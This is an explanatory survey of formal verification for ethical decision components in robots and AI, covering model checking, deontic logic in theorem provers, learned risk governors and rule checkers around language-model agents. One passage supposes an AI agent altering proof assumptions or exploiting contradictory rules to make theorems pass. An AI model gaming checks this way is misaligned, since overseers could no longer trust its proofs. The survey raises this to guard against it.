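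### Supplying every combination of inputs

During verification, an environment model replaces the cameras, the simulation and the arena without imitating them. When the component queries whether plan 1 or plan 2 is better for the human, the environment model can return any of three answers, and the checker explores what happens after each one. After following one run to its end, the checker goes back to the last query with an untried answer, supplies that answer and continues from there. It stops when no untried answers remain.

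The checker, AJPF, is adapted from a tool for Java programs. The robot's rules can be translated automatically from Python only if the programmer keeps to some restrictions. For example, the action part of a rule can't contain loops or branches, and a comparison has to be written as a series of "if" statements.

The model checker receives only the results of comparisons, not the distances themselves, so its conclusions hold whatever the thresholds are. For the same reason, it can't detect a bad threshold. If somebody entered 1.5 centimetres instead of 1.5 metres, nearly all plans would tie on the human's safety, and the robot would obey an order while the human walked into danger, yet the component would still satisfy every property in the proof. Bremner and colleagues describe the thresholds as part of the robot's ethics, so people need to review them along with the rules.

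### Asimov's laws as properties

Let x be the plan that the component has chosen and y any other available plan. The three laws then become:

```
First law:   always (chosen(x) → not better_for_human(y, x))

Second law:  always (chosen(x) and closer_to_destination(y, x)
                     → better_for_human(x, y))

Third law:   always (chosen(x) and safer_for_robot(y, x)
                     → better_for_human(x, y)
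                       or closer_to_destination(x, y))
```

In words, the component never chooses a plan if another would be better for the human. It rejects a plan that obeys the order better only if the plan it chooses is better for the human. It rejects a plan that is safer for itself only if the plan it chooses is better for the human or obeys the order better.

These versions follow the explanations that Bremner and colleagues give in words, because two of their printed formulas don't match them. With the comparison symbol defined as in their text, the formula for the first law forbids the robot to choose a plan that is *better* for the human than the alternative. The formula for the third law swaps the human's danger with the robot's, which makes it true of any component that obeys the first law, even one that ignores the robot's own safety. The first formula would have failed immediately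 in the search, so the mistakes are probably in the write-up. Still, a reviewer who wants to know exactly what the checker proved should read its input files as well as the paper.

All three properties also begin with "if the component has chosen x". A component that never chose anything would satisfy them perfectly and let the human walk into danger. Bremner and colleagues therefore added a further property for the case with three plans:

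```
eventually (chosen(plan 1) or chosen(plan 2) or chosen(plan 3))
```

### From 1,192 states to 1.7 million

With two plans to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and AJPF verified each law in less than a minute on a desktop computer. With three plans, Bremner and colleagues stopped the search after a week because the model had grown too large.

Adding one plan greatly increases the number of combinations to check. The environment model assigns five values to each pair of plans. The values for the human's safety, the order and the robot's safety each have three possibilities, because the plans can tie. The values for the walk and the wait have two each. One pair therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. Three plans form three pairs, which have 108³ = 1,259,712 combinations. Four plans would form six pairs, with more than 1.5 trillion combinations. The human may also be close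 to danger or not, which doubles these totals, and the component passes through several states for each combination.

The model checker quickly found a counterexample to the property that the component eventually chooses a plan. In it, the environment model could return comparisons that form a cycle, with plan 1 better than plan 2, plan 2 better than plan 3, and plan 3 better than plan 1. No plan then beats both of the others, so the component chooses none.

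Somebody has to decide what such a counterexample means. Here it exposed a fault in the environment model, which allowed comparisons of distance to form a cycle. This can't happen with real distances. If plan 1 leaves the human further from danger than plan 2, and plan 2 further than plan 3, then plan 1 leaves the human further away than plan 3. But if the comparisons reflected people's preferences about privacy, for example, cycles might really occur, and the component would need a way to deal with them.

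Other counterexamples reveal bugs in the program. Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite would always get back on its path after a broken fuel line had pushed it off. The proof failed because an instruction to move elsewhere could arrive while the satellite was dealing with the leak, and it would then try to go to two places at once.

### The assumptions behind the larger proof

Bremner and colleagues repaired the environment model by adding two assumptions. The first is that each individual comparison is transitive, meaning that if plan 1 is better than plan 2 and plan 2 is better than plan 3, then plan 1 is better than plan 3. The second is that the overall comparison is also transitive and that no two plans can each beat the other.

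This also made the search smaller. For three plans, a question with three possible answers per pair has 27 combinations of answers, of which 19 are transitive. A question with two possible answers has 8, of which 6 are transitive. So transitivity of the single comparisons leaves 19³ × 6² = 246,924 combinations, about a fifth of the original number. The search could now finish:

| | Two plans | Three plans, with assumptions |
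|---|---|---|
| States | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |
| First law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |

Model checking also showed that the component eventually chooses a plan, and this search took about three days. This model had about 1,400 times as many states as the one with two plans, and checking the first law took about 5,400 times as long.

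The assumptions are reasonable for distances, and Bremner and colleagues support them with informal proofs. They also assume that no two plans ever have exactly the same value on any measure, which is easier to violate, for instance if the software rounds its measurements. If the two best plans tie on every measure, including the walk or the wait, neither beats the other and the component chooses nothing.

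If an assumption is false, the proof for three plans no longer applies. The robot may still behave correctly, but nobody has checked what it does in that case. Engineers can use a runtime monitor to check for false assumptions while the robot works.

### A model that disagreed with the robots

BDIPython exists because an earlier attempt went less well. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to verify the ethical component of an e-puck, a small wheeled robot. The e-puck had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while one or two other e-pucks stood in for humans heading for the hole. The ethical component, a "consequence engine", simulated each possible action and chose the one with the best predicted result. The robot could save a human by driving towards them, which made them swerve.

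The original Python program mixed the ethical reasoning with the rest of the robot's control, so Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine from scratch. They also replaced the physical arena with a 5 by 5 grid. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole in the middle.

AJPF verified that the robot always reached its target, but not that the humans always stayed out of the hole. In some counterexamples the hole lay between the robot and the human, so the robot couldn't reach the human in a straight line without falling in. Dennis and colleagues then proved the weaker property that a human never falls in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

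They also exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The results were very different from those of the experiments with two humans:

| | Model | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Saved at least one human | 100% | About 58% |
| Saved both | About 28% | 9% |

The model's figures follow from the PRISM result that one human never fell into the hole and the other fell in with a probability of 0.71875.

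PRISM's calculation was correct for the grid, but the grid described the arena poorly. The modelled robot could cross the whole grid in one step, which made its job much easier than that of the real robot, which had to drive. The modelled robot also always began by moving to the same far corner, which put the hole between it and one of the humans. In the arena, the "humans" moved steadily towards the hole, and the outcome depended on small differences in when and in which direction they started.

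Dennis and colleagues got a more general result by checking the engine without any arena. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four actions. They proved that the engine chooses an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if every other action would too. This holds for any grid size and robot speed.

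Even this proof assumes two of the engine's design choices. The engine considers one action at a time, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones for the next step. It also ranks every human outcome above every robot outcome, so it would let the robot be destroyed to avoid coming slightly too close to someone.

Bremner and colleagues concluded from this work that an accurate model is difficult to extract from ethical code that is mixed into a larger Python program. Their library encourages programmers to keep the ethical rules separate, and the automatic translation replaces rewriting by hand. Both are much easier to arrange before the component is built.

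### The aircraft's emergency landing

The unmanned aircraft that Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* uses its ethical component only in exceptional cases. It normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan isn't working, it requests new ones from a planner, which labels each with the ethical principles it might violate. The aircraft then chooses the least bad plan.

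To compare two plans, the component looks at the worst violation in each. The plan whose worst violation is less serious wins. If these are equally serious, it compares the next worst, and so on. When the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site, it has three options (a higher rank is worse):

| Landing site | Principles violated, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with people in it | Don't collide with people (5); don't fly low (2) |
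| Field with power lines | Don't damage critical infrastructure (4); don't collide with objects on the ground (3); don't fly low (2); don't damage the aircraft (1) |
| Empty public road | Don't damage critical infrastructure (4); don't fly low (2) |

The component eliminates the field with people because its worst violation is a 5. The other two sites tie at 4, but the next worst violation is a 3 for the power lines and a 2 for the road, so the aircraft lands on the road.

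In that work, Dennis and colleagues model checked a head-on approach by another aircraft, not the landing. In this scenario, the other aircraft keeps matching the unmanned aircraft's evasive turns. The checker explored every order in which the available plans could succeed or fail, which took only 54 states and at most 25 seconds per property. It proved that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every plan not yet tried violates one that is at least as serious. In a longer paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) established in general that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs.

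Dennis and Fisher report a landing check that added an empty field to these three sites, giving only 16 combinations of available sites. Ethical choices like this one take little computation to check because they depend on a few yes-or-no facts.

The checking takes little effort, but all the hard questions must be settled when the labels and ranks are assigned. For these prototypes, programmers wrote the plans and their labels by hand. If a label is missing, the component can choose a harmful plan and the proof will still hold.

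The ranks can also be wrong. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* proposes a general order in which damaging the aircraft is worse than damaging property, but the ranks in its landing example reverse this. The reversal does not affect that landing, but it might affect another. In a further example, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can swerve left into the runway lights, swerve right towards a person, or carry on towards an aircraft with people on board. In the text, hitting the other aircraft is the worst violation, so the aircraft turns left. The printed program lists the ranks in the opposite order, and under the paper's method of comparison the aircraft would carry on towards the other one. This is probably a misprint. A proof that the component always picks the least bad plan according to its ranks would succeed with either version, but testing the component on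 a scenario with an obvious right answer would catch the mistake.

### Larger systems

The check covered three plans and took 76 hours, whereas a care robot could have dozens of things to consider. It was slow partly because AJPF belongs to a family of thorough but slow checkers that run the actual program instead of a simplified model. Bremner and colleagues point out that they accepted this slowness without getting the benefit of checking the actual program, since AJPF checked a translation of their Python code. As an alternative to a purpose-built checker for Python, they suggest running the code on a version of Python that works inside Java.

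*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) uses a different kind of model checker, MCMAS, which is made for groups of agents, to check teams of people and drones that respond to disasters. Its larger model has two teams with 11 agents in total. In one scenario, a drone with an almost empty battery can only crash into a football stadium or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. Engineers assign a value to each consequence and choose an ethical principle. Under the utilitarian principle, the drone may take the action with the highest value, even if that value is negative. Under "do no harm", it may take only actions with neutral or positive consequences, which rules out both crashes if the engineers count both as harmful.

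The researchers also use counterexamples as explanations. In another scenario, a drone needs a human commander's permission to crash into the team's own critical property instead of a public car park. The check for this permission fails, and the counterexample shows that the commander refused it. The engineer learns why the model blocks the crash and doesn't need to fix anything.

Going from one component to eleven agents is a clear advance, but the proofs cover less than this suggests. For several of the properties, the checker confirms only that the model moves from a given set of consequences to the set of actions the engineers had assigned to those consequences. The engineers also wrote the model in the checker's language, so somebody would still have to show that the software on a real drone matches it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had the same difficulty with the e-puck.

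Another approach is to check the structure of the rules without examining the component's runs. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, do this for medical decisions, using rules whose conditions can be true to a degree, such as "the risk is high". They turn the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for conditions and bars for the rules that connect them. From this they compute which conditions can lead to which others, and look for missing rules, contradictions, redundant rules and loops in which a rule depends on itself. Rules without these faults may still lead to bad decisions, so this analysis is useful preparation for checking the decisions but can't replace that check.

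Fisher and colleagues recommend checking the system in parts. For example, if one robot searches for survivors and another lifts rubble off them, engineers can check each robot separately, assume that messages between them arrive, and combine the results by logical deduction. The model checker then doesn't have to explore every combination of the two robots' states.

Deduction can also replace some of the search within a single component. Bremner and colleagues consider three plans sufficient because their component generates three interception points. But in the demonstrations with a walking human, it chose among five plans: those three points plus objects A and B. Five plans form ten pairs, which gives about 2 × 10²⁰ combinations before any assumptions, too many to search. A short argument covers any number of plans. The component chooses only a plan that beats every other plan, so if the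 three laws hold between a winning plan and one rival, they hold between the winner and each of its rivals.

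## Proving properties of ethical rules in a theorem prover

A theorem prover can check arguments like the earlier one about any number of plans. It can also check arguments about a whole ethical theory, independent of any robot, such as an argument that a set of rules never requires two incompatible actions.

In provers such as Isabelle and Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check and accepts a proof only if every step follows from a short list of logical rules. This check catches invalid steps whether a person, a search program or an AI system wrote the proof.

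The kernel doesn't check whether the assumptions are true or even consistent. This matters for ethical rules, which often state what to do after somebody has broken one of them. In a simple logic, such rules can contradict each other, and then one can prove anything from them.

### Obligation and permission

Deontic logic writes O*p* for "*p* is obligatory". The other basic notions follow from it:

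- *p* is forbidden if not-*p* is obligatory: F*p* = O¬*p*.
- *p* is permitted if not-*p* isn't obligatory: P*p* = ¬O¬*p*.

Obligation needs a different logic from necessity. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Ethics* that whatever is necessarily true is true, but people and machines sometimes fail to do what they ought to do.

The simplest system, standard deontic logic, adds two axioms to ordinary logic:

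```
K:  O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
D:  not (Op and O(not p))
```

Under K, if an implication and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if you ought to ensure that any guests you invite are fed, and you ought to invite guests, then you ought to feed them. D rules out conflicting obligations. Another rule makes anything provable by logic alone obligatory, which is a harmless technicality.

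### A contradiction from a broken duty

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, show how this logic fails on an example from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and if it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them. Suppose a contract also obliges the company to keep data that it processes lawfully, and the company has processed a customer's data unlawfully:

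```
1.  O(lawful)                 the main duty
2.  not lawful → O(erase)     the duty after a violation
3.  O(lawful → not erase)     the duty to keep lawful data
4.  not lawful                what happened
```

Logicians call the second line a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only once the company has broken its main duty. All four statements seem compatible, but the contradiction takes three steps:

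- Lines 2 and 4 give O(erase).
- By K, line 3 gives O(lawful) → O(not erase). With line 1, this gives O(not erase).
- D says that O(erase) and O(not erase) can't both be true.

In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If *p* is true, then "*p* or *q*" is true for any *q*. If *p* is also false, *q* must be true. Benzmüller and colleagues entered the example in Isabelle, which derived a contradiction within milliseconds. It also proved that somebody called Mary ought to be killed. A developer who asked whether the same rules protect the customer's privacy would also get a proof that they do, and the kernel would accept that proof.

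Dropping D to allow conflicting obligations would not solve the problem. O(erase) and O(not erase) together still imply O(erase and not erase), and since a contradiction implies everything, K then makes everything obligatory. The printed proof about Mary doesn't use D.

### Obligations that depend on circumstances

The usual remedy is a logic with conditional obligations. O(*p*/*q*) means that *p* ought to be the case given *q*. In the logician Lennart Åqvist's system E, the formula is true if *p* holds in all the best situations in which *q* holds. The rules become O(lawful), O(erase/not lawful) and O(not erase/lawful).

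A ranking of situations shows that these are compatible. In the best situation, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them. In the second best, it processes them unlawfully and erases them. Every other situation is worse. The best situation overall is therefore lawful, the best unlawful one includes erasure, and the best lawful one doesn't. The customer is in an unlawful situation, which the ranking allows.

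Benzmüller and colleagues ran the same three tests in both logics:

| Test | Standard deontic logic | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Find a situation where all the statements are true | None found | Found |
| Derive a contradiction | Derived | No proof within the time limit |
| Prove that Mary ought to be killed | Proved | Counterexample found |

In System E, the plain statement "the data ought to be erased" is false under this ranking, even after the violation, because in the best situation overall the company keeps the data. Software using System E therefore has to check what is obligatory given what has happened.

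In a different family of logics, rules are instructions for computing duties from facts, so they are neither true nor false. Benzmüller and colleagues had implemented only early versions of these logics.

### Testing for an empty proof

A reviewer can use the same three tests on any rule set, but should first add a violation of each main duty to the assumptions. In the data protection example, lines 1 to 3 are consistent even in standard deontic logic, and the inconsistency appears only when line 4 adds a violation.

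The first test uses a model finder, a program that searches for a situation in which all the assumptions are true. If it finds one, the assumptions are consistent. If it doesn't, they may still be consistent, because the model finders in Isabelle search only finite models. One student's logic of action over time needed infinite models, so a model finder couldn't show that it was consistent. A prover's failure to derive a contradiction within a time limit is only weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent.

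The test about Mary can catch a fault that the other two miss. In standard deontic logic without D, the four statements have a model, so no contradiction follows from them, but they still make everything obligatory, including murder. A reviewer should therefore always try to prove something absurd.

### LogiKEy

These experiments were part of LogiKEy, a framework for trying out ethical and legal theories in existing theorem provers. It has three layers: a logic at the bottom, an ethical or legal theory written in it, and an application, such as a smart home that must obey the theory. Problems in a higher layer can lead to changes in a lower one. In the data protection example, the legal rules stayed essentially the same while the logic beneath them changed.

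LogiKEy defines each logic within higher-order logic, which can express statements about properties as well as things. This avoids writing a new prover for each logic, which would take years. A deontic statement becomes a property of situations, and O(*p*/*q*) becomes a formula meaning that every best *q*-situation has the property *p*. Defining all of system E takes about 30 lines of Isabelle code.

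Those lines become part of the trusted base. A proof on paper shows that the translation of system E is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues warn that such a proof doesn't guarantee that the code is free of bugs, so they also recommend testing the code on standard problems.

Higher-order logic is also undecidable, so no program can answer every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues found that this often doesn't matter in practice. Their evidence came from the lower two layers of LogiKEy, and they left its use in real cars, homes and robots to future work. LogiKEy is still used for teaching, which is the subject of *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026).

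### Gewirth's argument for rights

The largest ethical theory that Benzmüller and colleagues describe is the philosopher Alan Gewirth's principle of generic consistency, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalized. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts at all is committed to recognizing certain rights:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
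4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent that acts for a purpose, so all of them have this right.

Philosophers have disputed the argument for decades. To formalize it, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined logics of conditional obligation, necessity and the word "I". Isabelle verified that the conclusion follows from their premises and definitions. Its automated tools also exposed some minor faults in the argument, which they fixed.

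The proof doesn't settle the dispute, but its printed version lists the assumptions behind each step. The step from "necessary good" to "ought" uses a separate postulate about goodness. Critics who accept the formalization but reject the conclusion have to say which premise is false.

Provers can reveal worse faults in a theory. One found a previously unnoticed contradiction in the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God and confirmed that Dana Scott's revised version was sound.

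### Kant's universal law

Most rule sets name the acts they forbid. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) instead tries to derive prohibitions from a general procedure of Immanuel Kant's. The procedure tests a maxim of the form "I will do this for that purpose" by checking whether the act would still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose did the same.

In the main example, Karli wants to borrow travel money from a friend by falsely promising to repay it. The proof uses three background facts: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if people believe it, and people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, nobody believes promises, and Karli's promise doesn't get her the money. But by acting on her maxim, she also wills that it does. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

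The proof does not assume that lying is wrong, which is an attractive feature. However, the third background fact is much too strong, since it implies that one false promise anywhere destroys trust everywhere. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional breaches, but expressing this would require a logic with words like "few" and "most". The result also depends on how somebody describes the act, so a murder described as "destroying a collection of cells" might pass.

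Olson wrote the proofs by hand, and they establish two prohibitions and a duty to help others. The paper argues informally that a surgeon may operate on a willing patient, but the printed rules appear to forbid this. Under one rule, if *p* implies *q*, anyone who wills *p* also wills *q*. The proofs apply this rule to implications that follow from the background facts. In ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything. So if the background facts include that the surgeon hasn't operated yet, then by willing to operate, she wills both that the patient lives and that the patient doesn't. Another rule makes that a contradiction, so the operation is impermissible, as is any other act that hasn't happened yet.

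Restricting the first rule to general laws would probably solve this. Testing an obviously innocent act can reveal this kind of fault. According to Olson, Singh had already tested a different Kantian system in Isabelle in 2022, using conditional obligations.

### Duties of a self-driving car

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas studied Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of six driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. Two of the rules, including "be careful of areas with limited visibility", were too vague to formalize. They formalized the other four in a logic by the philosopher John Horty, in which a car ought to ensure *p* if all of its best available actions guarantee *p*, whatever other drivers do.

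One rule is that "right-of-way is given, not taken". The first version required a car to ensure that it either stayed out of the junction or had everyone's permission to enter. A hand proof showed that if the car is sliding on a wet road and can't stay out, it ought to make everyone else give way, which is unreasonable. Under the replacement rule, a car never proceeds unless it has been granted the right of way. The same proof applies to this version, although it sounds more modest, so a car that can't stop ought to ensure that it has the right of way.

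They also examined Mobileye's position that a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and other cars. In Horty's logic, failing to refrain from something you could refrain from is the same as doing it. Mobileye's position therefore allows a car to help cause accidents between others, for example by braking repeatedly until the car behind it brakes and gets hit from behind. This result holds for any car that follows Mobileye's rules, provided the formalization represents them fairly.

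Shea-Blymyer and Abbas switched to model checking to examine a published controller for joining and leaving a highway, giving each transition a number for how desirable it was. Model checking showed that the car had no obligation to avoid collisions, because nothing it did could rule out being hit by someone else. They also modelled a second car that caused a collision only if it drove aggressively and the first car didn't yield. With a high value on yielding, the first car was obliged to avoid a collision in the next step. When they changed the values so that not yielding was also a best action, the first car lost that obligation and gained permission to drive assertively.

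Model checking can also confirm a property that holds trivially. In the original controller, the car already had permission not to deliberately drive defensively, because every possible future from that point was defensive. In Horty's logic, a car does something deliberately only if it could have done otherwise, so the permission held whatever values the engineers chose.

### An aircraft and a risk score

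Some work uses the vocabulary of deontic logic without its axioms. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) labelled the actions of an unmanned aircraft at an airport as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and removed forbidden moves from the model. They then used a model checker to check six properties, such as whether some path leads to take-off. With 40 obstacles, each check took 52 to 116 milliseconds.

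The speed is encouraging, but most of the questions were about whether something *can* happen. None was about whether the aircraft always avoids forbidden actions. The model leaves those actions out, so the answer would have been yes by construction. For the same reason, the model can't express what the aircraft ought to do after a forbidden action.

Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, used an automated theorem prover to examine COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and a program that predicts loan approvals. Their logic adds "always", "eventually" and "until" to standard deontic logic, so it can express the requirement that a system ought always to be fair. Both programs satisfied some of the required fairness and non-discrimination properties and violated others.

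Here the model was a function from a person's features to a prediction, and the prover worked with properties drawn from real data and predictions. A violation found this way is a real counterexample, but a property that holds for the data might still fail for people outside it.

The choice of logic is also a problem. Priya T.V. and Rao keep both K and D, so the contradiction from the data protection example can arise in their system. Finding that a program is unfair causes no contradiction by itself, but it does if somebody adds the natural next rules, that an unfair program must be withdrawn and a fair one must stay in service. The prover can then "prove" that the program has any property.

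### Choosing between a prover and a model checker

A model checker is usually the better choice for a particular controller with a limited number of states, because the search is automatic. A theorem prover is better for statements that cover any number of plans or agents, and for the consequences of a theory that no machine implements yet. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect the two methods to complement each other. Both could be used to verify the Asimov robot, with a prover extending the result for three plans to any number of plans.

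Model checking mostly requires skill in building models that are small enough to search but realistic. Theorem proving also requires finding proofs and, for ethical rules, choosing a suitable logic. LogiKEy reduces this work by letting people reuse logics that others have entered, and bachelor's students have completed projects with it. For the ethical or legal theory, Benzmüller and colleagues recommend a team of logicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who know the application.

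### What AI changes about the cost

The main reason not to use a theorem prover has been the human labour it requires, and AI systems now do much of this work. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), researchers connected AI agents to Isabelle so that the agents could edit files, look up known facts, call automated provers and see what remained to be proved. The agents translated two proofs about algorithms for programming languages into Isabelle code, one by a human expert and one generated by AI.

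Philosophical arguments are also being checked in theorem provers. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) studies Gödel's argument and checks every theorem in both Isabelle and Lean. Its author developed the Lean version and parts of the Isabelle version with Anthropic's Claude. A second proof in a different prover protects against a bug in either kernel, but the extra work used to be hard to justify.

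The kernel doesn't check the other software around a proof. The same study includes a program, also developed with Claude, that analyses how the proofs work. The author had to correct it repeatedly, including five times because of an outside reader's reviews, and some corrections changed its verdicts.

Contradictory rules are also more dangerous when proofs take little effort to produce. A person who spends weeks on a proof may notice that the rules imply something absurd. An agent looking for any valid proof may find the contradiction first and use it to prove the theorem, as Isabelle's automated tools did in the data protection example. An agent that can edit the files could also change an assumption to make a theorem easier to prove. Developers should therefore settle the assumptions before the agent starts, compare them with those in the final version, and rerun the tests for contradictions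 and absurd obligations whenever the rules change.

These tests are cheap too. The expensive part is now deciding which assumptions to accept and whether the formal statements mean what people intended.

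## Components that learn, and language models

Model checkers and theorem provers work on a description of how a component decides. When people write a component's rules, those rules make up most of the description. A trained neural network has no such rules to read. It turns an input into a judgement by multiplying and adding millions of numbers that training has adjusted, and no single number represents a rule such as "don't pour water on a laptop".

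A neural network's arithmetic is precise, so in principle one could verify it. But a proof needs a specification. To prove that a network never approves a harmful task, somebody would first have to define in a formal language which inputs describe harmful tasks. That definition could then be used to identify harmful tasks directly, leaving little need for the network.

Dennis and Fisher accept that current methods may be unable to formally verify components whose ethical judgement is purely learned, which leaves testing, including tests with cases that outsiders choose. Charisi and colleagues thought such components probably unsuitable for critical systems. Developers who still want a proof must instead prove a numerical fact about the network, a property of rules extracted from it, or the correctness of a separate program that checks its proposals.

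### A learned judge for a robot arm

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on sentences describing acceptable and unacceptable actions. Their governor reads a description of a robot arm's next task, and the model estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. A formula turns this into a risk score:

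```
risk = 0.6 × p
     + 0.2 × (1 − the larger of p and 1 − p)
     + 0.2 × (the variance of p and 1 − p)
```

If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. Otherwise it carries out the task.

The model classified 73% of the descriptions correctly. It accepted 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third, and rejected 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. Its error on new sentences grew during training while its error on the training sentences shrank, which means it was memorizing examples. The tests used written descriptions of simulated tasks, so they show little about a real arm near a real person.

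The paper is presented as giving formal compliance conditions, but its method is only the formula and the threshold, with no proof. Some facts about the formula are easy to prove. All three terms depend on *p* alone, and the score rises whenever *p* rises. A threshold on the score is therefore equivalent to a threshold on *p*, and the terms for uncertainty and variance never change which of two tasks counts as riskier. The score also can't exceed 0.7, so an engineer who set the threshold at 0.75 would unknowingly disable the governor. These facts hold for every input, but they don't rule out a model that misses a third of the unacceptable tasks.

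### Proving a numerical property of the network

Engineers can also prove numerical properties of the network itself. One method is to feed in ranges instead of single values and calculate the range of possible results at each step.

Suppose a tiny neural network decides whether a robot arm should stop near a person. From the arm's speed *s* in metres per second and its distance *d* from the person in metres, the network calculates h = max(0, 2s − d) and then a risk of 0.5h. The arm stops if the risk is at least 0.4. For speeds from 0.8 to 1.0 and distances from 0.5 to 0.6, h lies between 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 and 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The risk therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the arm always stops within these ranges. This calculation covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance. In large networks, the calculated ranges tend to become too wide to be useful, and more exact methods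 become slow.

The proof establishes what the network does within the stated ranges. Developers still have to measure how well it performs in other situations and how accurate the sensors are.

This works when danger corresponds to a range of physical quantities, but moral judgements about language can rarely be expressed that way. One set of test instructions for household robots includes filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop, and a harmless version that replaces the laptop with a houseplant. The two sentences are nearly identical, and no simple numerical range separates the harmful instructions from the harmless ones.

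### Getting rules out of a model, or putting them in

Charisi and colleagues give the example of a system by Anderson and Anderson that learns explicit rules from pairs of actions in which people have judged one action more ethical than the other. Each action has whole-number scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. The program searches for a principle that explains these judgments, and it can justify a decision by pointing to the cases behind it.

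A program might learn the rule "report a missed dose if the possible harm is at least 2" from a set of such cases about a care robot. Engineers can then check this rule for conflicts with other rules and prove that the component follows it. They can't prove that people will agree with the rule in new cases, but they can measure how often people do.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes extracting a whole program from a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool produced Python code that did the same task as the network. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example.

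An extracted program for addition can be checked against an exact definition, but "the more ethical action" has no such definition. A proof about the extracted program also applies to the program that runs in the machine only if the extracted program replaces the network. If the network stays, somebody has to measure how often the two agree.

Drechsler and Plump want to build rules into training instead. Formal Raising builds on Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion to educate a machine like a child, and on a recent proposal to teach language models values from the start of training. The program that compares actions by priority would evaluate possible actions during training, and the results would serve as examples for the model. Cases that the priorities don't settle would go to a human teacher. Some rules, such as non-discrimination, could be strict, so that no benefit would justify breaking them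 when an alternative exists.

Drechsler and Plump built only the comparison program and trained no model, so nobody knows how much such training would help. They point out that training can make a behaviour rare without ruling it out, so a guarantee would have to come from checking the model's actions while it runs. They consider verifying the internals of a large language model unrealistic with current techniques, and recommend verifying what surrounds it, such as its tool calls and its most safety-critical decisions.

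### Rule checkers around language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to send an email or move a robot's gripper. A rule checker can intercept each call before it takes effect. The checker examines only the proposed calls, so it can be used even if the model's internal workings are opaque.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Like SLEEC rules, they have a trigger, conditions and a response:

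```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The robot stops if it is about to pour onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet. So it won't water a plant that somebody forgot to list, but that mistake is safer than wetting something that should stay dry.

With these rules, a household robot agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, compared with up to 79% in a category without them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Wang and colleagues measured these effects but did not formally prove them. They also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the results show how well the rules handle anticipated hazards.

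OpenAI's o1 model then wrote the rules. For the household robot, 96% of the cases these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. In driving scenarios, o1's rules prevented five of eight traffic violations, while the handwritten rules prevented all eight.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof. A language model turns a request such as "the agent must not email people outside the company" into a Python function that allows or blocks actions, and writes formal conditions that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and then tries to prove that it meets the conditions, using a verifier called Nagini. If the proof fails, the language model uses the error report to revise the code.

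The proof shows that the function meets its conditions, but a language model wrote those conditions. If no user is available to answer questions, a model also picks the most plausible interpretation of the request. When the agent runs, another model call extracts the function's inputs, such as the recipients of an email, from the agent's text. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the verification is only as sound as the user's check of the conditions.

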